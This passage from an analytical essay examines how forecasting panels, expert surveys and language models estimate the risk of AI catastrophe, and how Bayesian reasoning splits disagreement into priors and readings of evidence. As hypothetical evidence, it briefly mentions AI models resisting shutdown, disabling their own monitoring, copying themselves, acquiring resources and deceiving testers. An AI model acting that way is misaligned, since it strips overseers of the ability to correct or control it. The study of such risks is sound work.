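| Inputs: superforecasters' stage medians in place of Carlsmith's | 5.1% to 0.2% | Down 25 times |

In these cases, replacing all the inputs changed the result far more than any change of structure did. Bates guessed that an expert could easily find a structural effect twice as large as the one he found, but even that would change the result by a factor of only about three. He may still be right that people who model AI risk spend too much effort on inputs and too little on structure.

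The comparison is based on very few cases. Two of the structural changes use the same survey of 42 volunteers, and Carlsmith deliberately made his shorter version agree with the longer one. The largest input change replaces all six figures at once, while each structural change alters one assumption. For a model that gives a very low risk, allowing for model error can have a larger effect than any other change in the table.

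A fairer test would put the same people's answers through several model structures. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that the field needs multiple models, and that differences between their results help identify the assumptions that matter most. Combining the results is harder, because weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but no model of AI catastrophe has a track record. A reader of Bates's first essay suggested surveying people on how good they think each model is, but the weights would then be another set of judgements.

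## What forecasting panels report and how their figures move

Models of AI catastrophe have no track record, but some forecasters have one for events a year or two away. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such forecasters about the risk of AI catastrophe in a 2022 tournament. It has since asked them again on a standing panel, and it now collects forecasts from language models every week. The definition of catastrophe is nearly the same each time, with AI causing the deaths of about a tenth of humanity or more, so differences in definition explain little of the gap between the results. Most of the gap has to come from who is on the panel and what they expect of AI.

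### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate, after which everyone forecast again. This let the researchers compare each side's forecasts before and after it met the other.

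The organisers wanted to pay for accuracy, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For questions about years after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say. For example, someone who believes the risk is 10% might predict a median of 2% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. If both predictions are right, that person scores well, and their own 10% doesn't affect the score. The organisers also offered bonuses to people who combined accurate predictions of others' forecasts with persuasive written arguments.

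Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for topics that are hard to score in the ordinary way. This method scores forecasters on how well they predict other good forecasters' estimates, in the hope that those who do this well also understand the question well. Hadshar, in a summary of the AI results written with the institute, reports some evidence that forecasters with this skill are also more accurate on short-range questions. It is unclear whether they are more accurate over decades.

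These were the median answers on AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

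The gap between experts and superforecasters is widest for 2100 when measured in percentage points, but widest for 2030 when measured in odds. The experts' odds of AI catastrophe are 35 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 7 times by 2050 and 6 times by 2100. One likely reason the ratio shrinks is that a catastrophe by 2030 requires dangerous AI to arrive very soon, and people who disagree about whether it will may still agree that it will arrive eventually.

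Comparing the two events for 2100 helps to locate the disagreement. The experts' figure for extinction is a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is about 18% of theirs. The groups therefore hold similar views on how often an AI catastrophe would go on to finish humanity off. On a logarithmic scale, about 84% of their gap on extinction is already there at the catastrophe stage. (These are ratios of medians, so the split is only approximate.)

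Several teams pointed out that killing everyone would be hard. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand, twice the question's threshold for extinction. An AI would gain little from hunting them down. That is a decent argument against extinction, but it has almost no bearing on a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, where most of the gap arises.

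Other arguments apply to both events. Sceptical participants doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, and expected governments to regulate AI and people to keep it away from critical systems. Worried participants answered that people would hand over those systems anyway for the sake of efficiency, and that a single careless developer might be enough. Both sides also cited the history of AI forecasting, with sceptics pointing to failed predictions of imminent AGI and worried participants to recent progress that had come sooner than experts predicted.

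The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. That top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may partly reflect knowing their colleagues.

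The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why few people changed their minds

Despite four months of debate and payments for persuasion, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants' accounts suggest that many of them argued rather little, so this result may not show that argument can't settle the question. In comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by the time it came. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous and often left hasty notes. Another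 participant wanted to set up calls to discuss assumptions because comment threads seemed inadequate for it. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The tournament therefore shows that people didn't converge under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what longer conversations would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk.

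### People who fear one risk tend to fear the others

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if people differed about AI only because they interpreted the evidence on AI differently. Whether someone thinks training produces power-seeking systems should not predict how they rate the danger of nuclear war.

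A simple model treats each estimate as the sum of a general outlook and an opinion about the particular risk:

log odds of a risk = general outlook + opinion about that risk

If one person's general outlook is higher than another's by 1 on a base-10 log-odds scale, their odds are ten times as high for every risk, before any difference over the details. The extinction figures for 2100 look a little like this, because the experts' figures exceed the superforecasters' by almost the same ratio for nuclear war and AI. A commenter quotes a median of 0.55% among nuclear experts for extinction by nuclear war, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For extinction by AI, the experts' figure is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, though, the gap on AI is more than five times the gap on nuclear war, and the institute's summary accordingly calls AI the topic of greatest disagreement.

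But the pattern doesn't hold throughout. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. The experts' odds were therefore only about 2.5 times the superforecasters', compared with 6 times for an AI catastrophe. The groups also seem to differ over something specific to AI.

The correlation also doesn't show that the general part is a prior. People may use the percentage scale differently, and someone who treats 1% as the smallest sensible answer will look worried about everything. The risks also overlap. Teams in the tournament named engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could kill large numbers of people, so a person who expects dangerous AI has a reason to raise the other estimates too. Some evidence also bears on every risk. For example, someone who decided during the Covid-19 pandemic that governments handle disasters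 badly might raise all three figures.

Social circles are another possible common cause. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people discuss all of these risks and read many of the same authors. These attendees may have joined because they already saw the world as fragile, or they may have come to see it that way from what they read there. The tournament surveyed them only afterwards, so its data are consistent with either explanation.

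### A panel that separates slow progress from rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked for the probability of AI catastrophe under different assumptions about how far AI will have advanced by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for each scenario, and the table adds the experts' overall figures.

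| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The overall figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half of what the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, although AI advanced very fast in between. The two panels consist of different people, and the tournament drew heavily on a movement in which concern about AI is common, so the drop doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

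Two experts could agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still give risk estimates for 2100 that differ fivefold, if one is sure that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid. This could happen even if they also agree about alignment and how well people would respond. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

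The figures for the rapid and slow scenarios differ fivefold, but the panel's overall figures lie between them and would move by less. If every expert became certain of the rapid scenario and kept their other views, the median would rise from 5% to 10% for 2100 and from 2% to 5% for 2050. The scenario figures are also not estimates of what a policy would achieve. A world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, such as fiercer competition between companies, so a government that slowed AI down couldn't count on reducing the risk from 10% to 2%.

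The assumed speed of AI progress hardly seems to change the estimated risk from other causes. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median share of the risk that experts attribute to AI is roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. Some experts on the panel would reject this division because they think AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it.

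Superforecasters on the panel consider smaller AI disasters at least as likely as experts do. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 is 70%, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Good Judgment's superforecasters showed a similar pattern when they answered Carlsmith's questions, nearly matching his probability of very expensive failures but disagreeing with him about what would follow. The panel's experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 much lower than that of a smaller disaster, at 2%.

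### How much weight the experts put on rapid progress

The scenario figures and the overall figures should fit together. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and *w* were the probability of rapid progress, then:

overall risk = *w* × rapid risk + (1 − *w*) × slow risk

*w* = (overall risk − slow risk) ÷ (rapid risk − slow risk)

For 2050 this gives (2% − 1%) ÷ (5% − 1%), or 25%. For 2030 it gives (0.3% − 0.08%) ÷ (1% − 0.08%), or 24%, but for 2100 it gives 37.5%. All three should be equal, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 regardless of the date by which the catastrophe must occur.

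Part of the problem is that the panel also has a moderate scenario. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, it accounts for some of the overall risk, so the formula's 24% is a ceiling on the weight for rapid progress. An earlier round of the panel, reported in *Introducing LEAP*, put rapid progress at 23% and slow progress at 28%, leaving 49% for moderate. With those weights, the moderate scenario would need a risk of about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100 to produce the overall figures. Moderate progress would then be barely more dangerous than slow progress until 2050, but more than twice as dangerous by 2100. That is possible, but the pattern seems more likely to result from the calculation than to reflect what experts believe.

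The weights are also uncertain. The earlier round asked people what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

Medians cause a further problem, as they did with Carlsmith's stages, because the median expert can be a different person in each row. Suppose three experts all give rapid progress a 50% chance. The first puts the risk at 1% under slow progress and 9% under rapid progress, the second at 2% under both, and the third at 3% and 5%. Their overall risks are 5%, 2% and 4%. The medians are 2% for slow progress, 5% for rapid progress and 4% overall, so the formula gives rapid progress a weight of 67%, though all three experts gave it 50%.

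A quarter fairly describes the published medians for the two earlier dates, but it is a poor guide to what any individual expert thinks. It does suggest that the overall figures are based on rapid progress being fairly unlikely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated AI progress over the preceding 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. A reader who thinks the panel is making the same mistake again can move towards the figures in its rapid-progress row without disputing its members' other beliefs.

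### Assuming that AGI arrives

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and estimate the risk of extinction again. The table compares these answers with the forecasts the same respondents gave during the tournament.

| Risk of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
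| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

When the forecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from 8.9 to 6, which closed 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Doubt about whether AGI would arrive by then therefore lowered both groups' estimates but explained only a small part of the difference between them.

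Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 brought the experts' and superforecasters' estimates much closer together. The forecasts assume AGI by 2070 but don't specify the year, so an expert who expects it in 2035 counts several more decades of danger before 2100 than someone who expects it in 2069. That difference matters less with a 2200 deadline. The superforecasters may also have expected any extinction to take longer.

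The comparison relies on small samples and differently worded questions. Only 21 experts supplied the earlier forecasts, and 23 answered the later questions. The tournament defined extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, while the later survey didn't define the word or specify AI as the cause, so a superforecaster thinking about the whole period to 2200 might have included nuclear war.

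### Language models as a panel

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each week every model on the panel runs its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute selects the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

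The 6% for AI catastrophe by 2050 is the median of four models' forecasts, which range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). A median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, and removing any one model would leave the median in that range. Replacing models could move it further. Since the institute always uses the highest-scoring models, a new release can change the headline figure even when nothing else has happened. The dashboard also lists each model's forecasts, so readers can check for this.

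| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts assuming rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' figures are well above those of the LEAP experts. If the experts' scenario figures are right, an assumption of faster progress in the models could explain only part of the gap, because an expert certain of rapid progress would still give only 5% for 2050 and 10% for 2100.

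The models' estimates are closest to those of the tournament's AI experts. This may be a coincidence, or it may be because the models search the web, where the tournament's results are easy to find. The close agreement in Kauk's later survey of language models also suggests that the models draw on published opinions. If they do, the table's last row partly repeats the rows above it.

### What the models say about faster progress

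The dashboard also tests how sensitive its risk forecasts are to AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later, then forecasts the risks again assuming that score is higher or lower than expected. On September 10, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, its estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

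For the same date, the LEAP experts' estimate more than triples, from 0.3% to 1%, when they assume rapid progress, meaning AI that rivals the best humans at nearly everything. The models' estimates were conditional on only six months of somewhat better results than they had predicted, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are less sensitive to AI progress than the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Such a test can only score questions whose answers are known, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track-record methods to distant events as an open problem. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy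 and beliefs about existential risk among the tournament's human participants.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Only one of the possible scores will have occurred by March 2027, so nobody will learn what would have followed from the others. Even for that score, a single outcome in 2030 can't show whether the risk was 0.67% or 0.47%. The question may also suggest its own answer, because a model or human expert asked to reconsider the risk of catastrophe assuming more capable AI can easily infer that the risk is supposed to go up.

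Forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for the outcome. A forecaster's overall estimate must equal the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each condition is. If a model's risk estimate is 1.4 times its overall estimate when scores are above the median, it must be 0.6 times the overall estimate when they are below. Raising the estimate for high scores while leaving it unchanged for low ones would be inconsistent.

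## Dividing a disagreement into starting points and readings of the evidence

A panel's median records where its members ended up, but two people can end up far apart for different reasons. They may have started far apart, or they may have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. To separate the two, write Bayes's theorem in log odds for each person and subtract one line from the other:

difference in log posterior odds = difference in log prior odds + difference in log likelihood ratios

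We can try this on two estimates from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median sceptic in their study put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The study defines existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Suppose Ruth holds the sceptic's estimate and Hugo holds the concerned participant's. Ruth's odds are 1 to 832 and Hugo's are 1 to 4, so they differ by a factor of about 208, or 2.32 in base-10 logarithms. The table gives three histories that would lead to exactly these estimates.

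| History | Ruth's prior | Ruth's likelihood ratio | Hugo's prior | Hugo's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different priors, same reading | 0.012% | 10 | 2.4% | 10 |
| Same prior, different readings | 1% | 0.12 | 1% | 25 |
| Some of each | 0.5% | 0.24 | 6.8% | 3.4 |

If the top row is right, Ruth and Hugo could agree about every paper on AI safety and their odds would still differ by a factor of 208. If the middle row is right, they started from the same prior, and the whole gap comes from how they read the evidence. We can't tell which row is right from their final estimates of 0.12% and 20%, because each estimate gives one equation with two unknowns, the person's prior and how strong they took the evidence to be. Anyone who claims that sceptics ignore the evidence, or that worried people simply started out worried, needs more than those people's final estimates to show it.

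People may also have seen different evidence, in which case the last term of the identity mixes what they saw with how they read it. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), traced part of their disagreement to differences in their exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

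Different exposure seems a weaker explanation for disagreement among people who argue about AI in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that opposing speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures, while Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But LeCun's premise could be an assumption he brought to AI or a conclusion he drew from watching it, so sorting premises by type doesn't separate priors from readings of the evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge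 that speakers' stated reasons may differ from the ones that formed their opinions.

### Where the prior ends

A prior is an estimate made before considering a particular body of evidence, so the share of a disagreement that comes from priors depends on where that evidence begins.

| Baseline | Ruth | Hugo | Ratio of odds | Share of final gap already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2015 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0% |
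| Start of 2022 | 0.5% | 5% | 10 | 44% |
| The day before their final estimates | 0.12% | 20% | 208 | 100% |

All three shares are correct. Ruth and Hugo's disagreement is entirely about the evidence if the baseline is 2015, and entirely about priors if the baseline is yesterday.

The same problem arises with evidence that has no obvious date. Hugo might base his prior partly on the extinctions of large animals that followed the arrival of humans. Ruth might base hers on the safety record of past technologies and treat the extinctions as evidence, which she finds weak. If they agreed to count the extinctions the same way, either as part of the prior or as evidence, their disagreement would divide differently between priors and readings of the evidence, though neither had changed their mind.

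Dividing the evidence into separate items is also difficult when the items depend on each other, because the effect attributed to each can depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose two safety institutes each report that an AI model tried to avoid being shut down. Hugo thinks either report, taken alone, has a 40% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not, a likelihood ratio of 4. But the institutes use similar tests, so once one has reported this behaviour, the other is more likely to find it too. Given one report, he puts the chance of the other at 80% if a catastrophe is coming and 40% if not, a ratio of only 2. Together the reports multiply his odds of catastrophe by 8, and whichever he considers first accounts for two-thirds of the change in his log odds.

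If Ruth thinks neither report means anything, we can't say which one she and Hugo disagree about more until we fix an order for the two. Taking logarithms doesn't help here, although it did with Carlsmith's stages, because those already come in a fixed order. Averaging over both orders would give each report half the credit, but that is a convention for dividing the credit and adds no information about what Hugo believes.

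### How the same report can drive people apart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained one way likelihood ratios can differ in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook. In his example, a man claims on television that a common drug is unsafe, and two viewers each apply Bayes's theorem correctly to his claim. Both begin 90% sure that the drug is safe, and both think he would certainly make the claim if it were not. One viewer trusts him and thinks there is only a 1% chance that he would say this about a safe drug, so that viewer's confidence in the drug falls to 8%. The other thinks he would almost certainly say it whether or not the drug was safe, and stays at 90%.

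In an invented version of the example, an AI company announces that its new model tried to disable its own monitoring. This time Ruth and Hugo both start with a 10% probability of catastrophe. They agree there is a 60% chance that an honest company would have such an incident to report if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance if not. They also agree that a company seeking publicity would report one either way. They disagree only about whether this company is honest, which is enough to give them different estimates after the announcement.

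| | Hugo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the company is honest | 95% | 10% |
| Probability of the report if a catastrophe is coming | 62% | 96% |
| Probability of the report if none is coming | 14.5% | 91% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | 1.05 |
| Probability of catastrophe after the report | 32% | 10.5% |

Hugo's 62% is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 100%, and the other figures are calculated the same way. After one report, two people who had agreed about the risk differ by 22 percentage points. The people who saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing may have reasoned much as Ruth does here.

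Under the log-odds identity, this whole gap counts as a difference in likelihood ratios, since the priors for catastrophe were equal. But the gap comes from the different beliefs they held about the company before the report appeared. People can therefore read the same evidence differently because they have different priors about something else.

The report also lowers Hugo's confidence in the company's honesty to 74% and Ruth's to below 2%. A second report like the first would widen the gap between their risk estimates, raising Hugo's to 42% and leaving Ruth's at about 10%. In this example, a long unbroken run of alarms would eventually bring Hugo's estimate back towards 10%, because an honest company would sometimes have nothing to report. Such gaps don't always close, however. Suen (2025) shows in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* that when people are unsure how biased a source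 is and disagree about it, long exposure to the same public information can push them further from each other and from the truth. The theorems about opinions merging avoid this because they assume that people are certain how to interpret what they observe, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz point out in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*.

People can even respond to the same evidence in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if evaluators found, by the end of 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nearly everyone said they would worry more. But a few of the concerned participants said they would worry a little less, because it would mean people were testing models well enough to catch such behaviour in time. For them, the finding is more probable in a world that avoids catastrophe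 than in one that doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is below 1.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nearly all of the disagreement about AI must come from priors. Astronomers agree on the mechanism of an asteroid impact, and each new observation of the orbit narrows their estimate, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe. A theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety both fit everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes the prior odds. A commenter replied that the everyday world contains an enormous amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, more than enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The essayist answered that the amount of evidence doesn't matter if both theories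 predict it equally well.

That answer is correct but incomplete, because the essay doesn't establish that the rival theories have predicted the record equally well. Another year without a catastrophe may be very weak evidence for either theory, but one theory could better explain how readily models deceive their testers or how governments respond to an accident. The essay also argues that the same news can push the two sides' views in opposite directions. If so, part of their disagreement lies in how they read the news.

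### Aumann's theorem

When Ruth and Hugo learn each other's figures, each learns that an apparently sensible person disagrees, which is new evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their figures and trust each other satisfy the common knowledge condition.

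Hugo and Ruth share a prior probability for each possible world. Hugo knows from his information which group of worlds contains the real one, and Ruth knows the same from hers, but her groups are different. The smallest set of worlds that they commonly know to contain the real one is made up of whole groups of Hugo's. His posterior probability of catastrophe is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every one of those groups, say 20%. The probability of catastrophe in the whole set is therefore also 20%. The same argument applied to Ruth's groups shows that her posterior equals the probability for the whole set too. Since they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so Ruth's posterior must also be 20%.

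Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, treating every bias as equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who saw heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and the one who saw tails gives it one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If each has seen several tosses and doesn't know how many the other saw, one exchange may not be enough. Aumann's result implies that if they keep revising and exchanging their figures, they will eventually agree, without having to describe any of the tosses. Econlib (2015), summarizing an argument by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, describes an opinion as a powerful summary of everything its holder knows.

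If Ruth and Hugo shared a prior and trusted each other to reason perfectly, they therefore could not keep their estimates of 0.12% and 20% while fully aware of each other's view. The shared prior has to cover every relevant question. In the example of the company's announcement, they agreed on a 10% probability of catastrophe but disagreed about whether the company was honest, so they did not have a common prior in Aumann's sense.

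Whether reasonable people should share a prior is disputed. The economist John Harsanyi, whose view Aumann discusses, held that people should assign different probabilities only if they have received different information over their lives. One argument for this is that a prior nobody can justify is an accident of temperament or upbringing, so Hugo has no reason to favour his own over Ruth's. Opponents reply that evidence alone often fails to single out one reasonable starting point. The principle of indifference gives conflicting answers for AI catastrophe, which supports their view. Even if Harsanyi is right, his view implies only that Ruth and Hugo should share a prior, not which prior they should share.

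Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and that this might count as evidence against common priors. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as disregarding unpleasant information. Both sides in the AI debate make this accusation.

People learn less from each other's opinions when they don't share a prior. When Ruth hears Hugo say "20%", she can't tell whether he has learned something she should know or has always been a pessimist. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) models people who cannot observe one another's priors. If the priors are correlated, people eventually share everything they know by announcing their beliefs in turn. If the priors are independent, some information is never shared, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely.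 A debate in which people mainly exchange p(doom) figures is close to the case of independent priors, which is a reason to ask for the prior and the reading of the evidence behind each figure.

### What people would have to be asked

Economists have separated some of these parts for ordinary forecasts. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied monthly predictions of American growth and inflation for 1991 to 2008, made between 24 months and one month ahead. They point out that comparing disagreement across several horizons can help distinguish different information from different priors, which is impossible with a single horizon. Growth tends to return to its average, so news about this month's economy is of little use for predicting growth two years away. Forecasters who still disagree that far ahead probably hold different beliefs about the average. The typical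 spread in growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points at 24 months and 0.07 at one month, and the same forecasters tended to be optimistic year after year. Patton and Timmermann concluded that priors, or the models forecasters used, mattered more than information.

AI catastrophe has no average rate to return to, so their inference doesn't carry over directly, but a series of dated forecasts from the same people would still help. To divide Ruth's and Hugo's disagreement, an interviewer would start with a baseline tied to a date and the evidence available by then. A figure recorded at the time is better than one recalled later, since people who know what happened tend to misremember what they expected. *Queer uses for probability theory* describes a method from the statistician I. J. Good that uses Bayes's theorem backwards to measure how strongly someone believes something. The interviewer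 could use it with people who struggle with small probabilities. If Ruth says that two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would bring her to 50%, her odds must now be 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, which is eight times the figure she gave directly.

The interviewer would then go through a list of named evidence in a fixed order. For each item, both people would say how probable it was if a catastrophe is coming and if none is, given the items before it. The result might look like this:

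| Part | Ruth | Hugo | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior at the start of 2020 | 0.2% | 4% | 21 | 57% |
| Language models improve faster than expected | × 1.2 | × 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Developers get models to follow instructions | × 0.5 | × 1 | 2 | 13% |
| Not accounted for | × 1 | × 2 | 2 | 13% |
| Final estimate | 0.12% | 20% | 208 | 100% |

Ruth's answers account for her final estimate. Hugo's odds have doubled for a reason he hasn't given. He may have left out some evidence, or he may have come to trust an old argument more, as Carlsmith did when he gave less weight to his sceptical gut feeling. Bayes's theorem covers the first case but not the second, because there Hugo has reconsidered an argument without any new evidence.

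The hardest part is getting meaningful likelihood ratios. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that people can supply them only if they can imagine living in each possible world. Ruth, who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, may have no clear picture of the years leading up to one. She would then be guessing how often developers in that world get their models to follow instructions. Hugo may have the same trouble picturing a future in which powerful AI is easy to control.

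Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of hindsight because people make them before the evidence arrives. They also give a likelihood ratio without anyone having to estimate it directly:

likelihood ratio = odds of catastrophe if the finding occurs ÷ odds of catastrophe now

Two of the participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers to the question about models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown:

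| | Blake | Yael | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 148 |
| If evaluators find these abilities by the end of 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 199 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 123 |

The finding would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for Blake and 1.5 for Yael. Its absence would have a ratio of 0.98 for Blake and 0.81 for Yael. Anyone can repeat this calculation for the other participants and questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include each person's conditional forecasts. After 2030, researchers could also check whether participants changed their estimates as they said they would.

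Whatever the evaluators find, Blake's and Yael's odds would still differ by a factor of more than 120. For this question, that difference is part of their priors. Some of it may come from how they read earlier evidence, but separating out that part would require a baseline from before the study and their likelihood ratios for what had happened since.

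## What attempts to resolve the disagreement found

Blake and Yael made their conditional forecasts in an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from its 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants by looking for people likely to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. This selection left out most people with estimates between 1% and 10%, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't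 measure how common either view is.

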